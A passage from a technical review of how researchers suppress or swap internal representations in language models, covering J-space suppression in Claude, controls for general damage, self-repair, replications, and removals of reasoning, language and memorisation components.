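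Projecting out a direction is a form of zeroing, so it has the same weakness. It should do less damage if the direction is inactive in most text, because later layers will often have received a value near zero along it.

### Where and how strongly

A small mistake about where to intervene can change which components seem important. An attention layer mixes its heads' outputs before adding them to the residual stream. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head's supposed share of the output after this mixing, which removes an arbitrary part of every head's contribution. The results had almost no correlation with those from the correct method (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

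The strength of a suppression depends on how many directions, token positions and layers it covers. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, report a case where removing a single J-lens direction seemed to have no effect, but an effect appeared when they removed ten. A model may therefore still perform a task under a weak suppression but fail at it under a stronger one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* removes the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position, at three strengths that differ in the range of layers they cover. Testing several strengths can show whether fluent text fails at only a slightly higher strength than reasoning does or holds up across a wide range of strengths.

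### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, one removal impairs task A but not task B. A double dissociation adds a second removal that impairs B but not A. The idea comes from the study of brain injuries. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example: damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

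A single dissociation can occur even if both tasks use one common resource. If two-step reasoning needed 80 units of that resource and fluent writing needed 30, cutting the supply from 100 to 50 would stop the reasoning and leave the writing intact.

A double dissociation rules out the explanation that both scores depend only on a single resource. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof, which it credits to Schmidt and Biafora. The proof assumes that having more of the resource never lowers either score. If reasoning is worse after removal X than after removal Y, then X must have left less of the resource. If writing is worse after Y than after X, then Y must have left less. X and Y can't each have left less than the other, so at least one score must depend on something else.

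Suppressing the J-space can by itself produce only a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require a removal that impairs fluent writing but leaves reasoning intact. Double dissociations do occur in language models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the neurons most important for one task reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains, and that the pattern held in both directions.

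Swaps can produce double dissociations too. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on reporting a colour and on applying a rule that depended on it. Changing one set of directions changed the reported colour but not the conclusion from the rule, and changing another set did the reverse. The separation was only partial in Falcon3, where changing the reporting directions also changed the conclusion 49% of the time. The Qwen result is some evidence against the idea that reporting and reasoning share one representation, though each figure came from a single run.

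Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that one can arise in a distributed network whose parts don't divide cleanly. This is less of a problem here, because reasoning and fluent writing could depend on different content without using separate modules.

### How uniform damage can look selective

A multi-step task can fail more often than a one-step task even if suppression harms every step equally. This can happen, for example, when suppression lowers each step's probability of success from 0.98 to 0.80, whatever the step is for, and one failed step spoils the answer.

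| Steps | Success before | Success after | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 80% | 82% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 51% | 54% |
| 5 | 90% | 33% | 36% |

If suppression lowers accuracy on each step from 98% to 80%, a single-step task keeps 82% of its score and a three-step task keeps 54% (0.80³ / 0.98³ ≈ 0.54). On a bar chart, the suppression would appear to target multi-step reasoning, although it lowers accuracy equally at every step. An analyst could correct for the number of steps in this example, because the cube root of 0.54 recovers the 82% for a single step. But real steps may not fail independently, and it is often unclear how many a model takes.

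The way a test is scored can also distort the comparison. GPT-2 small got every answer wrong on Huang's arithmetic task, so no removal could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, and a removal could sharply reduce its confidence without changing the top answer. Log-probabilities changed in both cases. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests has a floor too, since a model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the questions right.

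### Controls for general damage

The most direct control is to use tasks that are equally hard for the intact model. Han and colleagues' models averaged between 81% and 85% in all four domains, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in the harm from suppression. Suppression may still disrupt one task more easily than another with the same score, because a model may be barely right on one and confidently right on the other. The experiments on a passage's language and line width are more tightly controlled because they use the same passage and the same fact for each task.

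Another control is to remove a random set of components of the same size. Li and Subramani chose random sets with the same number of heads and blocks as the sets they were testing. For directions, matching the number is not enough. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that k random directions in a d-dimensional residual stream carry only about k/d of an activation's squared length. In a 5,120-dimensional stream, ten random directions would carry about 0.2%, while ten that the model is using would carry much more. Removing random directions could therefore seem harmless only because it removed so little.

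Experimenters can correct for this by matching the amount removed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control that adds features in random order until their combined contribution is as large as that of the features under test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds directions instead of removing them, and uses a stricter match in which the random directions disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the chosen direction does. The chosen directions still had a mean effect of 0.124 on the intended behaviour, while the effect of the random ones stayed near zero.

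The same matching would work well for suppression. Experimenters could strengthen a random removal until it harmed fluency as much as the J-space suppression did, then compare their effects on reasoning. They would have to do this separately for each model, since some models are more easily disturbed than others. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that random changes made some larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English.

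The Anthropic researchers also used a smaller, intact model as a reference, comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 under suppression with an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5. If suppression only made Sonnet weaker overall, its scores on different tasks should fall in roughly the proportions seen in Haiku. If Sonnet fell far below Haiku on some tasks but stayed above it on others, that would suggest suppression had a more specific effect. This evidence is helpful but loose, because a small model learns to work within its limits during training, and the suppressed model has had no such training.

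Swaps offer the best protection against the difficulty confound. General damage can easily stop a model from answering "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but there is no particular reason it would produce "6". If swapping "spider" for "ant" produces "6", the later step, which finds the number of legs, must still work well enough to do so for a different animal. This result shows that the content matters, without the need for evidence that the model is otherwise undamaged.

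### Activations outside their normal range

All these methods can create activations that the network never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. In the cases Grant and colleagues call pernicious, the altered activation triggers pathways that normal text never uses.

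A reasoning task could then fail because later layers received unfamiliar input, even if they didn't need what was removed. Repeating the experiment with a different replacement helps check for this. Li and Subramani's conclusions held with mean ablation as well as zeroing, and Han and colleagues got similar results with both.

Swaps have the opposite problem, because an abnormal pathway can produce the expected answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could switch them on. The researchers then used a common method to search for directions that change the answer when swapped. On a pronoun task, when the hidden pathways were of a kind that drove individual units outside their usual range, 81–100% of the method's successes depended mainly on those pathways. On this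 task, standard measures of how far the altered activations were from normal ones identified the false successes less well than chance.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in this way. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes from a restricted version of the search did so on a grammar task. The problem therefore seems uncommon unless someone searches for directions that give the desired result. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* used such a search to find its separate directions for reporting and reasoning, which is a reason for caution about them. J-lens vectors should be less vulnerable because they come from average effects on unrelated text, although Liu and Chen did not test them.

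### Later layers that restore what was removed

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that self-repair also occurred in several model families when they removed single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and it sometimes overcorrected.

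Self-repair sounds like an emergency response, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components are doing what they always do. In their account, a component's contribution to the answer is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal from an earlier component on the scale from +1 to −1, "own" is the part that does not depend on that signal, and γ is fixed. If own is 0.5 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1.5 in the intact model, so it works against the answer. When the earlier signal is neutral, it contributes +0.5. Nothing has switched on, but the opposition has gone. Of 81 directions that the researchers tested in four models, 68 responded reliably to the earlier signal, and 52 of those worked against it in this way.

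Whatever the mechanism, self-repair makes removed content look less important than it was. It could also create a false difference between tasks if a model compensates better on familiar prose than on unusual questions. Suppressing a whole band of layers gives later layers less opportunity to restore the content. Wang and Reid found that Ouro-2.6B, a looped model that runs its layers four times, reconstructs J-space content in every loop, so a removal has to continue through all the remaining loops.

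### The output word and the easy tokens

J-lens vectors correspond to words the model is disposed to say, so suppressing them could prevent it from saying the answer. On the prompt about webs, removing "8" would cause an error even if the model had reasoned correctly. The Anthropic researchers therefore did not suppress any word among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens. This protects the answer, but it also protects any intermediate that is a likely next word. Because the most likely continuations of ordinary text are protected too, the experiment tests whether fluent writing depends on other J-space content, not whether it depends on J-lens vectors for the words the model is about to produce.

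Averages over ordinary text can hide a lot of damage. Many tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, are easy to predict from the few before them. Suppose 90 of 100 tokens are like this, and the other 10 depend on something the model has inferred from the wider context. A suppression that changed 8 of those 10 predictions and none of the rest would leave 92% of predictions unchanged, despite disrupting 80% of the ones that needed the inference. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes examples of predictions that need such inference, in which the suppressed model writes something fluent but generic. Experimenters could avoid the problem by sorting tokens before the suppression and reporting the harm to each group separately. They could sort them, for instance, by how much the intact model's prediction worsens when it is given only the last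 few words.

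## Suppressing the J-space: what fails and what survives

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the broadest suppression experiment so far. The Anthropic researchers suppressed J-space content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it answered two-step questions, predicted ordinary text and worked on a set of fourteen tasks.

### Removing the active words and sparing the answer

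The researchers first run an undisturbed forward pass to get the model's ten most likely next tokens. They then run the same text again. At each token position, in every layer of a chosen band, they find the ten most active J-lens vectors, skip any that belong to those likely next tokens, and project out the rest. The light, medium and heavy versions differ only in which layers the band covers.

On the prompt about webs, this rule would protect "8" but allow "spider" to be removed. Wang and Reid took simple questions that three open models had answered correctly and removed only the J-lens direction for the answer. Qwen3.6-27B still gave 53% of its correct answers, Ouro-2.6B gave 19%, and Huginn-0125 gave none. A suppression that included likely outputs could therefore sharply lower a reasoning score without disturbing any reasoning.

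The experiment probably leaves much of the J-space intact, although the Anthropic researchers describe it as suppressing the J-space entirely. They had estimated that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once in the middle layers, and the procedure removes at most ten. Several of those ten may also be variants of one word. When Wang and Reid listed the eight highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position in their open models, 30–37% of the lists contained a pair that differed only in capitalisation or number. A model that can still do a task after suppression may therefore be using the J-space content that remains. This weakens any claim that a task doesn't need the J-space, but not the evidence that other tasks do.

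### Two-step questions and ordinary text

The intact model answered nearly all the two-step questions correctly. Suppression reduced its accuracy significantly, and heavy suppression brought it close to zero. The researchers then applied the same suppression while the model processed documents resembling its training text, and checked how often its top next-token prediction stayed the same. At most positions, the predictions changed far less than on the two-step questions.

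For both measures, the researchers also removed random directions across the medium range of layers. This check is weak if they matched only the number of directions and not the amount removed.

The contrast is exaggerated because every two-step question requires an inference, while most tokens in a document do not. The predictions that did change are therefore more informative than the average, and the researchers describe four of them. In one, the model had to use the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The others depended on the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a quoted speech, and whether a passage about an imaging technique concerned diagnosis or physics. In each case the suppressed model continued fluently but generically, and the removed vectors often corresponded to words for the missing information.

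An invented version of the botanist example shows how this can happen. Suppose the text is about to name the city where the botanist worked. The intact model has inferred that he was Swedish, so it gives "Uppsala" a probability of 0.5. The sparing rule protects "Uppsala" as a likely next token, but it doesn't protect "Swedish" or "Sweden". With those removed, the model might rank "London" first and give "Uppsala" a probability of only 0.05. The sentence would read just as well with "London". The loss on that token would rise from 0.69 to 3.0, but if the other 99 tokens in the passage were unaffected, the average loss would rise by only 0.023.

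These examples show that some ordinary next-token predictions depend on J-space content, but not how common such cases are, because the researchers chose them to illustrate disruption. Any division must therefore fall within next-token prediction rather than between next-token prediction and reasoning. It would be between tokens that follow from nearby text and tokens that depend on something the model has inferred.

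### The fourteen tasks

The test battery combines standard benchmarks with tasks the researchers wrote themselves. They scaled each score relative to intact Sonnet 4.5's score and included intact Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

| Task | What the model has to give | Result under suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | One of the listed options | Little or no change |
| Odd one out | One of the listed items | Little or no change |
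| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Words from the passage | Little or no change |
| Sentiment | A label | Little or no change |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | A label | Little or no change |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | A fact | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Two-step questions | A fact | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Analogies | The missing term | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed amount | The decoded text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
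| Translation | New text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarising | New text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnets | New text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), answered directly | A number | Much less robust than with written steps |
| The same problems with written steps | The steps and a number | Much more robust than without them |

Sonnet's scores on the five tasks at the top held up even under heavy suppression. This rules out the simplest form of the difficulty confound, because the suppressed Sonnet stayed near its normal score on some tasks but fell well below Haiku on others. The floor on multiple-choice scores doesn't explain the MMLU result, because the model stayed near its normal score rather than falling to the level of guessing.

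The comparison with Haiku can't show whether the tasks that failed are simply more fragile. The random-direction control could help, but the researchers describe it only for the two-step questions and ordinary text.

They say the surviving tasks need only shallow classification, comparison or factual recall, while the failed tasks require recall or free writing based on inferred content. The difference in the table seems simpler. In all five surviving tasks, the prompt supplies the answer or the model chooses from a few labels. In the seven tasks where the score fell below Haiku's, the model has to produce something that the prompt doesn't supply.

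The sparing rule may widen this gap. On a four-option question, all four option letters are probably among the ten likeliest tokens, so the rule protects every possible answer. In a translation or a sonnet, it protects only the likely next tokens at each position, so words the model is preparing for later can still be removed. Preparing those words is arguably the kind of planning the experiment should disrupt in a sonnet, but in a translation, removing them could just make the model lose track of the end of a phrase. The form of the answer can't explain the whole gap, though, because continuing a document and writing out arithmetic steps also require new text, and both hold up fairly well.

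### Why trivia questions are the awkward case

The Anthropic researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space. Many trivia questions seem to require little more than that, yet suppression lowered the model's TriviaQA score well below Haiku's. MMLU also tests knowledge, but it lists the right answer among its options, so the model only has to recognise it. Suppression may therefore impair recalling a fact without options to choose from, even when the question takes only one step.

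Severe damage to single lookups could produce almost the whole collapse on two-step questions, even if the J-space played no special part in combining the lookups. For example, if heavy suppression left each step with a 20% chance of success and the steps failed independently, the model would answer only 4% of two-step questions correctly (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). One good test would be to ask each half of the fifty two-step questions separately under the same suppression. If the model could still answer the halves but not the whole, the difficulty would lie in passing the result from one step to the next.

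The swap experiments make it likely that part of the difficulty lies in combining steps. Replacing an intermediate often led the model to give the answer implied by the new one, which damaged recall would not do. Answering many two-step questions therefore probably depends on the J-space, but the near-zero score may exaggerate how much of that dependence comes from combining steps.

Suppressing the J-space also lowers translation scores, though people might expect translation to be automatic in a model that writes fluently in many languages. Some features that the researchers examined with the J-lens suggest a reason. One transcoder feature responds to J-lens vectors for "water" in several languages, together with common French words, and promotes "eau", the French for water. Suppressing the J-space would remove some of this feature's input. Continuing a passage that is already in French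 doesn't require translation, so it may not need this route. The researchers did not test whether losing input to such features caused the drop.

### Arithmetic with and without written steps

The two versions of GSM8K are the best-matched pair in the battery because they use the same problems and require the same final answers. Suppressing the J-space did much less harm when the model wrote its steps. The researchers suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space. This fits Kudo and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-7B did the additions in simple problems as it wrote them out.

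However, the sparing rule gives the written version an advantage. In the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 from the earlier experiments, 21 is an intermediate result. When a model answers directly, 21 is not a likely next token, so the suppression can remove it. When the model writes "4 + 17 =", 21 is the most likely next token, so the rule protects it.

The point of writing a step is to turn an intermediate into an output, so this isn't simply a flaw, but it keeps the comparison from separating two possible benefits of writing. The model may need less J-space content when it can read earlier results in its own text, or it may need just as much at each step and keep it because the rule exempts it from suppression. Exempting the known intermediates in the direct version too would show how much the exemption contributes. The direct version is also likely to be harder for the intact model, which may account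 for part of the difference.

### Longer writing under suppression

The researchers tested a milder suppression on open-ended writing. They removed the ten most active vectors only in the first third of the workspace layers, from 38% to 54% of the model's depth, and asked the model to narrate its stream of consciousness. A language model graded how much each response used the language of experience. The score fell sharply in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although the responses remained fluent. The same happened when the models described another person's experience, such as waiting by the phone for dreaded news. These descriptions stayed detailed but read more like logs of events.

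Of the suppression experiments, these tests have the best controls for general damage. The researchers changed activations by the same amount, at the same layers and positions, but along directions from other sources, including the model's activations on unrelated text. Those changes left scores on the stream-of-consciousness prompts near normal. In a separate test on short stories, J-space suppression reduced the graded quality only slightly. The effect on the language of experience therefore doesn't seem to come from the size of the change. The tasks in the battery have no comparable control, so this evidence doesn't extend to reasoning.

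Fluent writing is more robust to suppression than two-step reasoning, but it isn't independent of the J-space under all conditions. In the same tests, removing more vectors or extending the suppression into later layers tended to make the responses less coherent. Haiku 4.5 lost coherence before its descriptions changed in any other way.

This can be true even if most next-token predictions change little. When researchers measure predictions on an existing document, they supply the original text at every position, so a changed prediction doesn't affect later ones. But when the model writes freely, each changed token becomes part of the input. If suppression had an independent 10% chance of changing each prediction, the model would have about a 12% chance of writing 20 tokens without a change (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Many changes would be harmless, but their effects could add up in a long response.

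### Heads that carry J-space content between tokens

Instead of removing J-space content directly, the researchers also disabled attention heads that seem to specialise in moving it from one token position to another. They chose these "broadcast heads" from the model's weights alone, using two measures. One was gain, which compares how strongly a head transmits J-lens vectors with how strongly it transmits random directions:

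gain = average of ‖W_OV v‖ over J-lens vectors ÷ average of ‖W_OV r‖ over random directions

Here v is a J-lens vector, r is a random direction, and W_OV is the matrix that maps a head's input to its output. Double bars denote a vector's length.

The other measure was whether the head preserves a vector's identity. If a head reads the vector for "spider", its output should point more towards "spider" than towards other words. The head scores 1 if "spider" ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. The researchers averaged these scores and compared the average with the same measure for random directions, so that a head that copied everything would score zero. They ranked the heads in the workspace layers on both measures, judged each by its worse rank, and selected the top 1%.

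They then set the selected heads' outputs to zero at every token position. As a control, they did the same to five random sets with the same number of heads in the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the top next-token prediction changed | 5% | 2% |
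| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 in the intact model) | 0.09 | No loss, and a slight increase |

For the last row, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message. The intact model could often name the concept in its reply. Disabling the broadcast heads reduced the rate by about five-sixths. It also reduced experiential language roughly a third as much as full J-space suppression had.

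The result clearly dissociates reporting from routine prediction, and the researchers did not choose the heads based on which tasks would fail. But the reporting task was particularly likely to suffer because it required moving information between positions, which is the function the researchers had selected these heads for. The concept entered at the user's message, and the model had to name it several tokens later.

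They did not report the effect on two-step questions or arithmetic. A model can in principle do both lookups of a two-step question at the same position, so disabling these heads might do little harm there. The result is therefore stronger evidence about reporting than about reasoning. Disabling the heads also had some effect on ordinary text, changing predictions more than twice as often as disabling random heads did.

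### A deleted concept that comes back

In September 2026, Wang and Reid tested J-lens suppression on one standard transformer and two looped ones. The standard model, Qwen3.6-27B, has 64 separate layers. Of the looped models, Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers 16 times, with two layers before the block and two after. They asked each model questions about a concept named in the prompt and counted how many of its correct answers stayed correct under suppression. The table shows the results of suppression throughout the targeted layers of each model.

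| What they removed | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction for an unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The direction for the concept in the question | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| Ten J-lens directions that best reconstructed the activation | 64% | 0% | 4% |
| Ten J-lens directions for random words | 97% | 88% | 93% |

Wang and Reid also used the looped models to test whether later processing can restore what an experimenter removes. When they removed the concept's direction only during Ouro's second loop, all 42 answers survived, because later loops recomputed the concept from the prompt. Only 6 survived when they removed ten directions during the same loop. A version of Ouro further trained in reasoning gave similar results.

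Therefore, if suppressing one concept has no effect, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't need it. The same is true of standard transformers because of self-repair.

In Huginn, by contrast, removing ten directions near the end of its repeated processing destroyed every answer, but removing them slightly earlier left 27 of 28 intact. Wang and Reid attribute this difference to the lens, because a J-lens direction in Huginn remains valid for only about two repetitions. The result of an experiment can therefore depend as much on where researchers intervene as on how much they remove.

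The looped models' near-total failure is weaker evidence that they depend on J-space content than it looks. Wang and Reid removed the ten directions regardless of what they represented, so they may have removed the answer itself. They also probably removed different amounts from each model. Fifty J-lens vectors accounted for an average of 4.3% of the variance in Qwen's activations, 10.2% in Huginn's and 21.5% in Ouro's. Qwen, with the smallest share, kept most of its answers, while the two looped models lost almost all of theirs. The random-word control matched the number of directions removed but not the variance they accounted for. Wang and Reid also did not measure the effect on fluent text, so we can't tell whether the suppression was selective.

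### An open replication that found no selectivity

*JLence*, the small independent reproduction, did compare reasoning with automatic tasks, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In two Qwen2.5 models, it removed the most active J-lens vectors at each position as the model wrote, varying the number of vectors and the range of layers. Reasoning did not collapse and sometimes improved, apparently because the suppression stopped the models from answering with blanks like those on an exam paper. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the suppression harmed automatic tasks more than reasoning, and the output became a mixture of languages. Removing random directions did at least as much harm.

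For Gemma-2-9B, *JLence* removed a fixed set of 40 directions derived from the J-lens.

| Removed from Gemma-2-9B | Drop in multi-step reasoning | Drop in automatic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 directions derived from the J-lens | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| 40 random directions | 31.8% | 42.9% |

*JLence* concludes that the suppression was not selective, since removing J-lens directions and removing random directions harmed reasoning about equally. The reasoning scores support this, but the full table is more ambiguous. Removing the J-lens directions harmed reasoning roughly twice as much as automatic tasks, while removing random directions harmed automatic tasks more. If the 3.8-point gap in reasoning were reliable, this would be a double dissociation. But the gap is small enough to be noise, and a fixed set of directions is a poor substitute for the J-space, whose active vectors change from token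 to token.

*JLence* also failed to reproduce the selective effect of swapping a passage's language. When it replaced Spanish with French, the models identified the language as French but also continued the passage in French. In Gemma-2-9B, agreement with the original continuation fell from 100% to 24%.

*JLence* suggests that selectivity appears only in much larger models, because smaller ones use the same concept directions for everything. The loss of coherence in Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, fits this idea. But *JLence* estimated some of its lenses from very little text, and its procedure did not include Anthropic's rule for sparing likely outputs, so model size isn't the only possible explanation. Repeating the Anthropic procedure on open models of several sizes would help separate these explanations, especially if the results were compared with a random removal strong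 enough to harm fluent text equally.

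## Suppressing reasoning, memory or language features

The J-lens determines what a J-space suppression removes, so a flaw in the lens could distort the whole result. Other researchers have chosen what to remove without the lens, by contrasting reasoning questions with factual ones, one language with another, or memorised text with ordinary text. If reasoning and fluent writing depend on different content, these removals should separate them in compatible ways. They partly do, but they group arithmetic and factual recall differently.

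### A direction between reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on questions that need reasoning with activations on questions that need only recall. They asked GPT-4o to rate how much reasoning each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, requires on a scale from 0 to 1. Questions rated above 0.5 went into the reasoning group, along with the word problems of GSM8K and its multilingual version, MGSM. The memory group contained the other MMLU-Pro questions, factual questions from PopQA and Chinese humanities questions from C-Eval. At each layer they computed

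r = (average activation on reasoning questions) − (average activation on memory questions)

using the activation at the last token before the answer. They did this for Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

In all eight models, activations on reasoning questions mostly pointed along r, and activations on memory questions mostly pointed the other way. In the base version of Llama 3, a question's position along r closely followed GPT-4o's rating (rank correlation 0.84). Coding problems, which need both reasoning and memory, fell near the middle. The pattern was similar in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three of the four models, so next-token training probably produces it.

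To change the balance, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of r to the activations at every token of the question, in one layer:

h′ = h + αr

They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions, and tuned its size on separate validation questions. Across four base models and six datasets, 22 of the 24 scores rose and the other two stayed the same. Gains on GSM8K ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 points. The largest gain was in Gemma 2, from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro. Because they chose α to suit each kind of question, the scores were unlikely to fall much.

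Varying α over a range is a better test. As α dropped below zero, accuracy rose steadily on the memory half of MMLU-Pro but fell on GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems made by changing the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell less on GSM8K, and rose slightly at α = −0.05. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly remembering it.

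General damage would not raise one score while lowering another. But subtracting r differs from removing it. If a memory question is at −2 along r, projecting r out moves it to 0, while subtracting one unit of r moves it to −3, further from the reasoning questions. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off along one direction, but not that either ability can work without that direction.

Another of their tests is weak. They took 184 questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose activations' position along r did not match GPT-4o's rating, then moved the activations to the matching side. Accuracy rose from 0 to 21%. Because all the original answers were wrong, almost any disturbance that changed them would have raised accuracy, so the result needs a comparison with random directions.

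### Removing language-specific components

J-space suppression supplies only half of a double dissociation. The nearest candidate for the reverse half, a removal that damages fluent writing and spares reasoning, comes from Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*. They averaged a model's final-token activations on questions in each of 11 languages, then split these averages into a part common to all the languages and a few directions along which the languages differ. They removed the second part from each activation:

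h′ = h − λPh

Here P projects an activation onto the language-specific directions and λ sets the strength of the removal. In the main experiments, the researchers removed these components in the middle layers and restored them in higher ones. They tested ten open models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how much each model's average score across languages rose.

| Benchmark | Smallest gain (points) | Mean gain | Largest gain |
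|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths problems, 11 languages) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| XWinograd (common-sense reasoning, 5 languages) | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| M-MMLU (knowledge questions, 8 languages) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

All 30 averages rose, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the smallest gains are weak evidence on their own. Qwen2.5-3B gained 2.2 points on MGSM in one comparison and 3.2 in another. The second gain brought it to 59.0%, close to the 60.3% it reached after reinforcement learning on 7,500 maths problems. Removing more of the language-specific components tended to raise MGSM scores, and amplifying them lowered scores, most steeply in QwQ-32B.

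Removing the components improved accuracy in nearly all layers, but removing them from the top layers often stopped the models from answering in the language of the question. Stronger removal made them default to English. So the models need language-specific content in the top layers to write in the right language, but they can do the maths without it.

Together with the J-space result, this looks like a double dissociation, but the two results are not closely comparable. One comes from Claude and the other from open models. Removing language features also disrupts the choice of language rather than fluency, since a good English answer to a Swahili question is still fluent. Applying both removals to the same model and scoring the same tasks would be a much stronger test.

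The gains might also come from a shift towards English. In Qwen2.5-7B, the removal moved activations for other languages towards those for English, which hardly moved. Models usually reason best in English, so making a Swahili question look more like an English one might help even if reasoning in English depends heavily on language. Scores on the English questions are a partial check, because such a shift can't explain gains there. They rose by only about 1.0 point on average on MGSM, with one model accounting for more than half of that, but by 2.3 points on XWinograd, not far below the 2.9 for all languages. The main comparison is with the intact model, however, so it doesn't show what removing random directions would have done.

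These language-specific directions seem to contain more than the language's name. Swapping only the name in Claude's J-space did not change the language of the continuation, but removing the whole set of directions from the top layers of open models did. This difference may not hold in small models, where *JLence* found that swapping the name was enough to change the language.

### Removing weights for memorised text

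Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited a model's weights instead of its activations. They wanted to remove the parts of the weights used to recite memorised passages and keep the parts used across many texts. They distinguished the two by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upward when the weights change.

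Memorisation produces high curvature on individual passages but low curvature on average. Suppose changing a widely used component gives a curvature of 1 on each of 100 passages, for an average of 1. Another component, which the network uses only to recite one passage, gives a curvature of 50 on that passage and 0 on the other 99, for an average of 0.5. Removing the components with the lowest average curvature would therefore remove the second component first.

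For a weight matrix W, the researchers estimated curvature from two matrices:

A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]

Here a is the input to W, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output, and E is the average over about 20 million tokens. If v_j is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ_j, and u_i is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_i, then the component of W that links v_j to u_i has coefficient u_iᵀWv_j and estimated curvature λ_iμ_j. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, the researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

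| Kind of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Surprisingly, the edited model got worse at arithmetic. On MMLU-Pro, its maths score dropped from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Accuracy on deducing the order of three objects rose from 56.4% to 60.8%, but accuracy on counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

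Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may need narrowly used weights even without memorisation. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations. The edit's effect on factual recall was more clearly linked to frequency. Recall of common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy in naming who runs a company fell by 78%.

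A rival method, trained specifically to suppress memorised passages, provides a good control for general damage. It raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 23.6, slightly more than the curvature edit, which raised it to 22.8. Yet the model kept 90% of its GSM8K score under the rival method and only 66% under the curvature edit. The curvature edit's effect on ordinary text therefore doesn't by itself explain the loss of arithmetic. The control isn't perfect, because the rival method made the model write nonsense after many memorised openings, so the two edits probably did different kinds of damage.

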